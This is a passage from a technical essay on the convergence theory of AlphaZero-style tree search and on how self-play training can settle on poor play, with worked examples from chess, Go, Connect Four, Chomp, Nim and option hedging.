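The argument also suggests a rate. A worse move costs Δ on each of its *cP*√*N*/Δ visits, so its total cost is *cP*√*N*, whatever the size of the gap. Adding up all the worse moves and dividing by *N* gives an average that is too low by about

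$$\frac{c\,(1-P_*)}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *P*<sub>\*</sub> is the prior of the best move. If that prior is 0.5, the shortfall is about 0.02 after 800 simulations and 0.003 after a million, using AlphaZero's growing *c*. But this only holds once everything further down the tree has settled, and the argument doesn't say when that happens.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) arrives at the same visit counts by a different route. It proves that PUCT's visits approximately follow the distribution *y* over moves that maximises

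$$\sum_a Q_a\,y_a - \lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{K+N}$$

where *K* is the number of legal moves and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far *y* is from the prior. The weight λ<sub>*N*</sub> is the price of departing from the prior. In a chess position with 35 legal moves it is 0.093 after 100 simulations, 0.044 after 800 and 0.010 after 80,000. As it goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on the moves with the highest average. This result also needs every prior to be above zero. It treats the averages *Q* as given, so it does not by itself show that they approach the minimax values.

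### What the published theorems cover

Nobody seems to have published the full argument for AlphaZero's rule in two-player games, or a counterexample to it. The nearest published theorem is in Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter's *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023). Their program plans for one agent among several, without access to everything the others observe. It assumes the others follow policies from a known set and uses PUCT to choose its own actions. They prove that the search converges to the best plan if every prior is above zero and *c* is large enough.

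The weak point in their proof is the regret bound, which they take from Rosin's work on PUCB and treat as equivalent to UCB's. The program uses AlphaZero's formula, PUCT, which is a different rule. They conclude that the error shrinks like log *N* / *N*, but PUCT gives worse moves about √*N* visits, so the error should shrink only like 1/√*N*. At a million simulations, ignoring constants, that is 0.001 instead of 0.000014. Convergence is still plausible, because the argument above does not depend on Rosin's bound.

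A computer-checked theorem in *Agent-UCT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same structure as the argument for PUCT. The method searches for good sequences of language-model calls, where each complete test of a sequence costs money. It uses UCT with a predicted cost subtracted from each score. The theorem holds even if the predictions are wrong or change in any way during the search, as long as they stay within fixed limits and the penalty disappears once the program has paid for everything once.

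Li and colleagues first show that UCT's growing bonus eventually outweighs any such penalty, so the search tries every sequence. After that point, they can bound the number of visits to poor choices, and the total loss of quality grows only logarithmically with the number of tests. They checked the proof in Lean.

Misleading network estimates resemble these penalties because both are bounded and eventually lose their effect. But the theorem covers UCT's bonus in problems with one decision-maker and no learned priors. Its constants can also grow severely with tree depth.

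### What a realistic search can promise

Convergence in the limit guarantees almost nothing about a search that a computer can finish. In the middle of a game of chess or Go, nearly every simulation ends at a new position, so the averages consist almost entirely of network estimates. The worst-case bound on the error of such a search is the largest error the value network makes at any position the search might reach. If the network mistakes even one of these positions for a certain win when it is lost, that error is the largest possible and the bound rules out no answer.

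Plain UCT's rollouts can be just as misleading as AlphaZero's networks, and neither the 2006 theorem nor the later one by Shah and colleagues gives a useful bound for a search of ordinary length. AlphaZero therefore gives up less than is commonly claimed.

### A chain that defeats both rules

Even with exact results and no networks, UCT and PUCT, AlphaZero's rule, can take extremely long to find the best move. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed this for UCT with a one-player game now called the D-chain. Orseau and Munos corrected the proof in 2024 and extended it to PUCT.

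In a chain of 20 positions, a player can stop or continue at each one. Stopping gives a reward of 0.95 at the first position, 0.90 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the twentieth. Continuing all 20 times gives a reward of 1, so that is the best plan. But until the search reaches the end, continuing always looks at least 0.05 worse than stopping.

Suppose AlphaZero's rule gives both moves a prior of 0.5, and *c* is 4. The first simulation to reach the end has to choose to continue at every position on the way. Just before that simulation, the bonus for continuing must therefore exceed the bonus for stopping by at least 0.05 at each of these positions.

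- Continuing has had no more visits than stopping, so each position has had at least twice as many visits as the next one along the chain.
- If the next position has had *m* visits, this one has had at least (*m*/40)². Dividing all visit counts by 1,600 makes this simpler, because the count is then squared with each step back towards the start.

The last position has had at least 2 visits. Doubling that number at each step back gives at least 4,096 visits at the ninth position, which is 2.56 when divided by 1,600. Squaring a number larger than 2 once for each of the eight remaining steps gives more than 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. AlphaZero's rule needs at least that many simulations to find the prize. A breadth-first search, which looks at everything one level at a time, would need about 2<sup>20</sup>, or a million, in a full tree of the same depth.

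Orseau and Munos report a much larger number for this case, 2<sup>2048</sup>, but their formula gives it only if its base-2 logarithms are replaced with natural logarithms. This does not affect their conclusion. AlphaZero's actual constants make the result worse, because *c* starts at 1.25 instead of 4, so the search explores less at first. With equal priors, the same calculation then gives more than 10<sup>220</sup> simulations.

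Under UCT, the visit counts grow even faster. If a position has had *m* visits, the one before it must have had at least e<sup>*m*/800</sup>. Doubling the count at each step back along the chain gives at least 32,768 visits at the fifth position, so the fourth must have had at least about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The count for the third has more than 300 trillion digits, and the counts for the second and first are larger still.

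Coquelin and Munos also tried a polynomial bonus with the same shape as the one that Shah and colleagues later analysed. They calculated that it would need more than 10<sup>156,837</sup> simulations at depth 20, but they made a mistake in an exponent. The corrected inequalities give a lower bound of only 524,288 simulations, which is no more than a breadth-first search needs. At depth 25, the lower bound is about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, compared with 34 million for a breadth-first search.

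UCT does converge on the chain. Coquelin and Munos point out that it visits every position infinitely often and that its regret eventually grows only logarithmically. The problem is the period before logarithmic growth begins, which they call the transitory phase. The chain is an extreme version of a sacrifice whose benefit appears only at the end of a long forced line, like the one in Plaskett's puzzle.

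Equal priors are a poor model of a trained policy network, and the number of simulations needed to find the prize depends heavily on the priors. If the network gives continuing a prior of 0.99 at every position, the unvisited stopping moves have tiny bonuses, so the search goes one position further with each simulation and finds the prize after about 20. If the network gives continuing a prior of 0.01, the squaring begins almost at once, and the number of simulations needed has more than 600,000 digits.

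| Search of a chain of depth 20 | Simulations needed to find the best line |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero's rule, prior of 0.99 on continuing | About 20 |
| Breadth-first search of a full tree | About 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Polynomial bonus | At least 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> |
| AlphaZero's rule, equal priors | At least 10<sup>77</sup> |
| AlphaZero's rule, prior of 0.01 on continuing | At least 10<sup>600,000</sup> |
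| UCT | More than a number with 300 trillion digits |

All three rows for AlphaZero's rule use *c* = 4. A good value network would also help, because if it rated the second position close to 1, the search would not favor stopping. The search time therefore depends on the networks. It can be a fraction of a second or effectively forever, and no theorem determines which it will be in a given position.

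A simpler change removes the problem in the chain. As published, AlphaZero's search can return to a finished game repeatedly, counting the same result again each time. A program could mark finished games as solved, and then mark any other position as solved once every move from it leads to a solved position. If the search never returned to a solved position, every simulation would reach a new position. The chain has only 41 positions, counting the endings, so the search would find the prize within 41 simulations under any selection rule.

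Orseau and Munos acknowledge that their bounds do not apply to a search that marks solved positions. To make the bounds apply, they suggest replacing the chain's endings with an infinite tree, so that the search always finds more positions to visit after a poor choice. In a finite game, a search that marks solved positions needs at most one simulation for each position in the tree. That is about two million simulations for a full binary tree of depth 20, but chess has far too many positions for this limit to be useful.

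### When even the limit fails

The convergence argument fails if a good move has a prior of exactly zero. Its exploration bonus then stays at zero, and because AlphaZero starts unvisited moves at the value of a loss, the search doesn't visit it unless every other move also looks lost. Policy networks normally compute their probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero, but a program that stores priors with limited precision may round a small one down to zero.

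Schwartz and colleagues guard against this by mixing a uniform distribution into the priors at every position, whereas AlphaZero adds noise only at the root. In their experiments, the uniform distribution had a weight of one half, which would raise every prior to at least 0.002 in a Go position with 250 legal moves. By the waiting-time formula, with *c* = 1.25 and a gap of 0.5, the search would then try any move within about 40,000 visits to its position. Such a large uniform share also weakens the network's guidance, although they found that their results hardly depended on the size of the share.

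Removing moves from the search has the same effect as giving them a prior of zero. Some problems have too many possible actions for a program to list. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) handles these with Sampled MuZero, which runs PUCT on a random sample of the actions. An action outside the sample has no weight in the formula, so the search never tries it, however many simulations it runs. If the program draws 20 actions using the network's probabilities, it misses an action with a probability of 1 per cent about 82 times in 100. The paper proves convergence as the number of sampled actions grows, not as the number of simulations grows.

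Learned rules are a more fundamental change. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to find the position that follows a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game and its result. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules in all three roles with a network that learns to predict what matters for planning. MuZero still gets the list of legal moves at the root, so it never plays an illegal one, but it has no such list deeper in the tree.

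MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value. The search always uses the network's predicted values and never an actual result, so the network's errors continue to affect the search however long it runs. If the search settles on anything, it will be the best play in the learned model. A longer search cannot reveal that the model is wrong, because the search has nothing else to compare it with.

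The rule that guarantees convergence in AlphaZero can do harm in MuZero. PUCT eventually tries every move with a prior above zero, and in MuZero's tree that includes illegal moves. MuZero quickly learns to give these moves very low priors, which keeps them out of short searches. But an illegal move with a prior of 0.0001 and a gap of 0.5 gets its first visit after nearly a million visits to its position. The network then has to predict the result of something it has never seen in training.

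MuZero also has to learn rules that a simulator would apply. In chess, a game can be drawn after too many moves without a capture or a pawn move. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero's network the last 100 board positions as input, instead of AlphaZero's 8, so that it could predict such draws correctly.

Losing these guarantees did not visibly weaken MuZero's play in Go. It played as well as an AlphaZero with the exact rules, even when both searched for ten seconds a move. This is good evidence that the learned model is accurate in the positions that strong players reach, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy in unusual positions. The comparison also doesn't show how close either program is to perfect play.

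| Condition | Plain UCT | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search tries every move without end | Yes | Yes, if every prior is above zero and the program cuts no moves | The same, but the moves include illegal ones below the root |
| Leaf errors lose their influence | Yes, in the limit | Yes, in the limit | No, every result is a network estimate |
| The bonus fits the drifting rewards | Yes for convergence; the proof of the 2006 rate has a gap | Yes for convergence; no proven rate | No proof |
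| The simulator is exact | Yes | Yes | No |
| The search finds the best move in the limit | Proven for finite games | Follows from the argument above, but no full published proof | No |
| Useful bound for a search of ordinary length | No | No | No |

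## How self-play training can settle on a poor solution

The convergence argument for AlphaZero's search takes the networks as given, but they are trained on the program's own games. No theorem guarantees that this training leads to good play. It can settle on poor play because the program learns only from positions that its own games reach.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero repeat four steps.

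1. The current network plays games against itself, with a search before every move.
2. For each position, the program stores the share π<sub>*a*</sub> of the search's visits that each move *a* received at the root. When the game ends, it adds the result *z* from the viewpoint of the player to move.
3. Training adjusts the network on positions drawn at random from recent games. The priors *p*<sub>*a*</sub> move towards the visit shares, and the value *v* moves towards the result.
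4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The adjustment lowers the loss

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + \kappa\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The last term, with a small constant κ, keeps the parameters from growing large, which limits overfitting.

Suppose the search gave 600 of its 800 visits to one move and 200 to another. The network had given each move a prior of 0.5 and the position a value of +0.2, and the player went on to win. The value term is then 0.64 and the policy term 0.69. Even if the priors matched the visit shares, at 0.75 and 0.25, the policy term would still be 0.56. The loss therefore stays above zero even when the network has nothing left to learn from its data.

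The self-play loop works because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network's priors alone. Training the network to copy the search gives the next search better priors and the value network better games to learn from. AlphaZero trained on 44 million self-play games for chess and 21 million for Go.

According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaGo Zero required each new network to win 55 per cent of its games against its predecessor before using it, and AlphaZero dropped this test. KataGo has a milder test, which requires a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Such tests can catch a network that has become weaker, but they cannot catch a mistake that both versions make, because neither will exploit it.

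### Approximate policy iteration

This loop resembles policy iteration, a standard method for decision problems that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The evaluation step finds the value of every position if play continues with the current policy. The improvement step then switches the policy, at every position, to the move with the highest value. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, describe AlphaZero as an approximate version of this method. AlphaZero uses game results for evaluation and search for improvement.

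The exact method reaches the best policy after a finite number of rounds. In a board game, the first round finds the best move in any position where every legal move ends the game, since the results are known. The second round therefore evaluates these positions correctly and finds the best moves in positions at most two moves from the end. Each round extends perfect play by one move, so the process takes no more rounds than the longest game has moves.

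AlphaZero's values, however, are only estimates. If they are off by up to 0.02, the move that looks best can be 0.04 worse than the best move. In the worst case, a player who loses 0.04 on each of 40 moves loses 1.6 in total, which is more than the difference between a draw and a loss. A round of training can therefore make the policy worse. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* states that the search improves the policy as long as its values are accurate enough for the current policy. The training data also come from several recent versions of the program, so the value network learns an average over policies that the program no longer follows.

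AlphaZero also does not update every position. Silver and Barreto give a form of policy iteration that can update positions in any order, but it still requires every position and move to come up infinitely often. Even at 200 positions a game, AlphaZero's 44 million chess games contain fewer than 10<sup>10</sup> positions, while chess has some 10<sup>47</sup>.

Finally, the exact method stores a separate value for each position, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Correcting the network's output for one position therefore changes its output for others. This sharing lets AlphaZero evaluate positions it has never seen, but it also lets training on one part of the game undo progress in another. The convergence theorem of Shah, Somani and colleagues requires that this not happen, a condition they could not establish for deep networks.

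### Two meanings of "local optimum"

Maggiolo and colleagues' warning that AlphaZero's networks may end up in a poor local optimum can mean two different things.

One way self-play training can settle on a poor solution is by fitting the network poorly to its games. Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. It can stop where no small step helps, even though very different parameters would give a much lower loss on the same games. In that case the games contain the information needed to play better, but the network fails to learn it. A larger network or another random start might help.

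The other way training can settle on a poor solution is self-confirming play, in which the network fits its games almost perfectly but the games never reach the positions that would reveal its mistakes. More training on the same kind of game will not correct those mistakes, however well it minimises the loss, so the program needs different games.

The training loss is a poor guide to which of the two has happened. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. In Connect Four, the policy loss fell quickly and then levelled off with persistent oscillations, while the value loss kept spiking. Kong and colleagues suggest that the network's training targets shifted as its own games changed, and that errors in its outputs fed into the targets for later games. This is plausible,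 but a loss also levels off when it reaches its lowest possible value, which changes with the targets.

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero's playing strength rose steadily during training, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. The program also abandoned some of its early mistakes. After 10 hours of training it preferred a weak move in corner openings, but by 47 hours it most often played a sequence that human professionals also use, and it later moved on to a new variation. But strength against earlier versions does not measure mistakes that all the versions share.

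### How a winning move disappears

Suppose a player can choose between a move that wins by force and one that only draws. The network gives the winning move a prior of 0.3 per cent and the drawing move 99.7 per cent. With a loss scored as 0 and a draw as 0.5, the waiting-time formula gives about 10,000 simulations before the search first tries the winning move, but a training search has only 800.

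All 800 visits therefore go to the drawing move, so its policy target is 1 and the winning move's is 0. The game ends in a draw, as the network predicted, so the value term of the loss is zero. The policy term is −ln 0.997, or 0.003. Their sum is nearly zero, although the program misses a win every time it reaches the position. If the two priors were swapped, the network would favor the winning move, but its policy term on the same data would be 5.8.

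Training then lowers the prior further. Each update changes a move's logit in proportion to the difference between its prior and its target. That difference is only 0.003 here, so the prior falls slowly, and more slowly as it gets smaller. But the number of simulations needed before the search first visits the move grows fast as the prior falls.

The mistake also affects earlier positions. Because the value network rates the position as a draw, the search does not favour moves that lead to it, and the position may come up less often in later games. The opponent does not exploit the error either, because it uses the same network.

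If the search finds a winning idea in similar positions, the network may generalise and, without any special measure, raise a prior that was too low. This is a major advantage over a table of positions, and AlphaGo Zero's progress shows that self-play can correct many errors. Errors are most likely to persist when the winning idea looks unlike anything in the program's games.

The same effect occurs in a milder form in ordinary positions. Wu notes that the search usually stays close to the priors unless it runs many simulations, so the policy improves only slowly. If every move looks equally good, the network learns to repeat its own priors.

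### Noise, random moves and forced visits

AlphaZero's main protection against settling on a poor solution is the root noise in self-play. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, the noise raises a move's prior of 0.3 per cent enough for the move to be visited in about one search in five. In a Go position with 250 legal moves, this happens in about one search in 40.

If the value network rates the position after the winning move as nearly won, the move's average value jumps above that of the drawing move. The remaining simulations then go mostly to the winning move, and the policy target changes at once. If the network does not rate the position as winning, a single visit does harm, because one visit out of 800 gives the move a target of 0.125 per cent, which is below its starting prior. The move would need an average of 2.4 visits per search just to keep a prior of 0.3 per cent.

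Wu saw this problem in informal tests of KataGo. A move that the noise had brought up could be good, but if its first evaluation was negative, the search dropped it. KataGo therefore forces extra visits. Once a move at the root has had one visit, the search makes sure that it gets at least

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P'_a\,N}$$

where *P*′<sub>*a*</sub> is the prior with noise and *N* is the number of simulations so far. Suppose the noise has raised a move's prior to 2 per cent, and the network values the resulting position at only 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. AlphaZero's rule would give the move one visit in 800 simulations. Forced visits would give it six, which may be enough to find the follow-up. Because of the square root, the forced share shrinks in longer searches.

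Most of the moves that noise brings up are bad, and training on the raw visit counts would train the network to give them more probability. After the search, KataGo therefore corrects the training target by removing the forced visits, except those the normal selection rule would have given the move based on its results. It also drops any move left with a single visit. This separates how the search explores from what the network learns, whereas AlphaZero uses the same visit counts for both.

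KataGo also varies the length of its searches, because the policy target needs long searches and the value target needs many games. Early in training, it searched 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and it trained only on the turns with long searches. This averages about 225 positions per turn, so the same computation produces more than twice as many games as searching 600 every time. With these and other changes, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation. That figure covers all the changes together, so it does not show how much the forced visits contributed.

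Adding noise to the priors also removes the guarantee that search will produce a better policy than the network's own, as *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* points out.

Choosing moves at random in proportion to their visits helps only in part. It takes the program into a wider range of positions, but a move without visits has no chance of being played, so the winning move in the example stays out of the games. Trudeau and Bowling's version of AlphaZero chose moves this way only for the first ten moves of each Connect Four game, and the number of distinct positions visited started to fall sharply at that depth. Doing so for longer would reach more positions but would also add more deliberate mistakes to the games.

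### Starting games from other positions

A more direct way to make a program face positions its games avoid is to start some games from those positions. KataGo's developer tried this in 2019 with a single problem, the 120th in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post by Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo began, both KataGo and earlier programs missed many of the problem's key moves.

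KataGo trained for another week on 28 graphics processors, starting from its strongest network. About 70 per cent of the games began from the problem or from positions in its variations, and the rest were ordinary games. By the end, the program had learned to play most of the problem well, though it found one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days. It also suggested new moves that would turn a win for Black by 3 points into a win for White by 1 or 2.

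This is good evidence of self-confirming play, because the new run used much the same training process and mainly changed the games. However, it was a single informal run, and many starting positions came from solutions people had already worked out. It is unclear whether KataGo would have found the key moves if every game had started from the original problem. The method also requires someone to know where the program is weak. Jane Street suspected that insufficient exploration was a cause of such weaknesses in Go programs generally.

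Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit chooses the starting positions automatically. It keeps an archive of positions that came up in earlier games or were only examined during search. Each new game starts from either the normal opening position or a position drawn uniformly at random from the archive. The random choice of moves begins at that starting position, so the program also explores late positions that AlphaZero rarely reaches.

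In one set of experiments, AlphaZero and four versions of Go-Exploit were each trained 30 times on Connect Four and 9×9 Go. At the end of training, Go-Exploit scored between 59 and 64 per cent against AlphaZero in Connect Four, and between 64 and 67 per cent in Go. In Go, the mean squared error of its value network was between 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero. These errors were measured on games that started from the normal opening position, as all of AlphaZero's training games had, but not all of Go-Exploit's.

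These results mainly show that AlphaZero learned more slowly than Go-Exploit, not that it was permanently stuck. Against a fixed opponent in 9×9 Go, AlphaZero eventually reached about the same score as Go-Exploit. In Connect Four, it could also do so with different settings, but took longer.

An equal chance for every position becomes wasteful once the program has mastered most of them. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, prefer positions that the program has misjudged. After each game, they give position number *t* the score

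$$\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}(V_i - z)^2$$

where *T* is the last position of the game, *z* is the result and *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is the search's value for the move it chose at position *i*. They call this score regret, but it measures wrong evaluations, not lost reward as in a bandit problem. A position that the search rates at +0.6 in a game that ends in a loss adds 2.56 to the sum, and a correctly judged loss adds nothing.

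Positions that the search examined but the game did not reach have no result, so their scores have to be estimated. Most positions score close to zero, and the scores change as the program improves, which makes them hard to predict. Tsai and colleagues therefore train an extra network output only to rank positions by score. The top-ranked position from each game competes for a place in a small buffer, and if the game never reached that position, a second extra output estimates its score.

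Half of all games then start from a position in the buffer. The chance of choosing a position is proportional to the tenth power of its score, so a position with twice another's score is about a thousand times as likely to be chosen. After each replay, the program averages the old score with the new one, so a position it has learned to judge correctly gradually drops out of the buffer.

Tsai and colleagues trained AlphaZero, Go-Exploit and their own method on three games, with the same number of training positions for each. They measured final strength in Elo and played matches against established programs, namely KataGo in Go, an alpha-beta program in Othello and MoHex in Hex.

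| | 9×9 Go | 10×10 Othello | 11×11 Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo lead of the new method over AlphaZero | 76 | 70 | 84 |
| Elo lead of the new method over Go-Exploit | 96 | 50 | 122 |
| AlphaZero's win rate against the established program | 45.5% | 51.7% | 83.6% |
| Go-Exploit's win rate | 49.5% | 52.9% | 89.2% |
| The new method's win rate | 53.6% | 57.8% | 91.1% |

The new method came first by both measures in all three games. AlphaZero had a higher Elo rating than Go-Exploit in Go and Hex but did worse against the established programs. Go-Exploit learned faster early on but later lost its advantage, which Tsai and colleagues attribute to its uniform choice of positions.

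The experiment most relevant to getting stuck began with a larger AlphaZero network for 9×9 Go, already trained for about 1,060 GPU-hours. It won 69.3 per cent of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. Tsai and colleagues continued its training in three ways, for about 100 GPU-hours each. Its win rate was 70.2 per cent after ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2 per cent after Go-Exploit, both within the margin of error of no change. Training from misjudged positions raised it to 78.2 per cent.

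Ordinary self-play had therefore stopped improving the network at this budget, although the network still had room to improve. But the results do not show how far the improved network was from perfect play. They also come from a small board, with only two runs per method. Ordinary training might have made further progress given much more time.

Tsai and colleagues also report that the average score of positions in the buffer fell between entry and removal, from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go and from 0.848 to 0.657 in Hex. They take this as evidence that the program corrected its mistakes. Part of the fall would happen without any learning, because a position enters the buffer after scoring unusually high, often in a single game, and a replay would usually score lower by chance.

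### Where AlphaZero avoided the trap

The hedging experiments by Maggiolo and colleagues suggest the opposite. In the main tests, an investor has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The investor owes money if the share rises, and can offset this risk by holding part of a share and adjusting the amount over time.

Deep hedging, the standard machine-learning method for this problem, trains a network to choose the holding at each trading date. It simulates many markets and adjusts the network by gradient descent to improve the average outcome. Maggiolo and colleagues prove that the value of a holding has a single peak if the investor always prefers more money but is averse to risk, and trading costs are convex (each additional unit costs at least as much to trade as the one before). Small uphill steps then lead to the best holding.

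The conditions fail in the test markets. A trade costs 0.25 per share, up to a maximum of 0.05, so trading half a share costs the same as trading a fifth of a share. This creates two good holdings with worse ones between them, and a method that moves in small steps can end up at the less good of the two.

Before turning to options, they tried both methods on two simpler problems with two-peaked rewards and five actions to learn. They trained each method 100 times on every test. The table shows how often each method found all five correct actions in the first two tests and how often its first trade was at the higher peak in the others.

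| Test | Deep hedging | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of five actions | about 10% | about 85% |
| Five actions that depend on a random market | 0% | 100% |
| Option with nine possible share prices | about 26% | 100% |
| Option with prices rounded to two decimals | about 13% | about 97% |

For the option with nine prices, the researchers could calculate the best first trade exactly, so the comparison does not depend on either program's own estimates. The peak that deep hedging reached on this option seemed to depend on its random starting parameters. The researchers had tuned deep hedging's settings extensively for these problems, but in the first test they used a standard AlphaZero design without tuning.

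Maggiolo and colleagues also checked whether AlphaZero's advantage came from its access to the market's exact probabilities. They trained a version of MuZero, which had to learn those probabilities, on the same 10 to 500 price histories as deep hedging. MuZero needed less data than deep hedging to reach the same quality.

AlphaZero did better because its search compares separate actions, so it can try a holding of 0.6 directly, without first passing through the worse holdings between that and its current choice. The experiments are strong evidence that search helps a program avoid settling on a poor solution, at least in problems with a few dozen possible actions.

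These tests provide much less evidence about self-confirming play. An untrained network spreads its priors roughly evenly, which gives each of 21 actions a prior of about 5 per cent, about sixteen times the prior of the winning move in the earlier example. Each episode in the first two tests also had only five decisions. And the program was not playing against itself. The market moves in the same way whatever the investor does, so the program had no opponent with the same weaknesses and could not steer the market away from prices that it handled badly.

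Maggiolo and colleagues did not compare AlphaZero with any other reinforcement learning method, or test it on historical prices. In the first test, about 15 of the 100 AlphaZero runs missed at least one of the five actions, even though the problem has only about 4.1 million possible sequences and each run trained on 150,000 episodes.

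## Mistakes measured against perfect play

In a solved game, an oracle gives the right answer for every position, so researchers can count a program's mistakes instead of comparing it with other programs. Error rates vary widely. On one Chomp board, a briefly trained AlphaZero missed the win in more than half of the winning positions it reached. Leela with 400 simulations per move made a mistake in about one in 29,000 chess endgame positions.

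The number of mistakes also depends on which positions the test includes. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call a program a champion if it always gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, and an expert if it finds a best move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion need not be an expert, because it can steer its games towards positions it plays well.

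### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues compared the moves of their Connect Four and Chomp programs with an oracle's. They also trained a version with an extra term in the loss that pulled the policy towards the oracle's best moves in positions from self-play. The search and the value targets stayed the same.

In Chomp, a player removes a square along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. In Connect Four and on all the Chomp boards in the study, the first player can force a win.

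| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9×10 | Chomp, 10×11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves matching the oracle, plain AlphaZero | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Moves matching the oracle, with oracle labels | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Games without a mistake, plain AlphaZero | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Games without a mistake, with oracle labels | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Matches in random positions, plain AlphaZero | 58.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
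| Matches in random positions, with oracle labels | 76.8% | 100% | 82.9% |

What counts as a miss differs between the two games. In Connect Four, the oracle ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, so a move that wins two turns later than necessary is a miss. Kong and colleagues print one plain AlphaZero game move by move, and 8 of its 39 moves are misses. Three of them only delayed a win or hastened a loss. The other five changed the result that perfect play would lead to. The first of these was the opening move, which was two columns from the centre and turned a won game into a lost one. In Chomp, any winning move counts as correct and positions that are already lost are not scored, so every miss gives the opponent a won game.

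On both rectangular Chomp boards, plain AlphaZero opened with a losing move in all 60 games. The 10×11 board has only one winning opening among its 110 squares. The program played reliably well only when few squares were left.

It did much better on square boards, finding a winning move every time there was one in the sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. Square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the same move in the other. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for boards like 9×10.

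In 117 of the 814 Connect Four positions that the player to move would lose with perfect play, that player won because the opponent later made a mistake. Results like these give the value network wrong training targets.

The oracle labels did not change the network's design, so the network could represent a much better policy than self-play had taught it. Even so, the program trained on those labels, which played 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board, missed the win in 6 of 35 random positions, so it was closer to a champion than to an expert.

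The experiments were small. Each Chomp program trained on 7,000 games and each Connect Four program on 14,000, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million for chess. Kong and colleagues trained three programs per setting and tested only the final networks. With 56 random positions, the 58.9 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. The results are good evidence that a short training run does not produce perfect play, but they provide little evidence about a long one. Because the tests measured only the moves played, they also cannot separate the policy's errors from those of the value network.

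### Nim and the parity problem

Zhou and Riis chose Nim because its perfect strategy is short enough to teach in a few minutes. The game starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player starts looking for the winning move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, there is one 1 in the eights column, two in the fours, two in the twos and five in the ones.

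| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, some move makes every column even, and that move wins. Here the first and last columns are odd, and taking the whole heap of 9 makes both even.

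Parity (whether a number is odd or even) is hard for a neural network to learn from examples. Training works in small steps, so the network learns features that are partly right before it finds the exact rule. In chess, such features are useful because a player with an extra queen usually wins, whatever else is on the board. Nim has no such features, because hiding a single heap removes nearly all the information about who is winning.

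Self-play makes this worse because an untrained program plays almost at random, so its game results are unreliable labels for the value network. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network guessing the parity of moderately long inputs.

An AlphaZero-style program trained on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps started with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. The program ran 50 to 100 simulations per move, with more on the larger boards.

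| Heaps | Positions in the game | Value network's accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

The policy also got worse as the board grew. With five heaps, its top move was right far more often than a random move, but with seven the two were right about equally often. The seven-heap program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training, even though its value network's predictions were still no better than guesses.

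With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9. The policy gave a prior of 97.4 per cent to taking 8 instead. The value network correctly rated the position after that move as lost, but the search still failed to find the win in 4.2 million simulations. It visited the winning move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all. AlphaZero's search must find the move eventually, but 4.2 million simulations is more than a thousand times the number of positions in the whole game.

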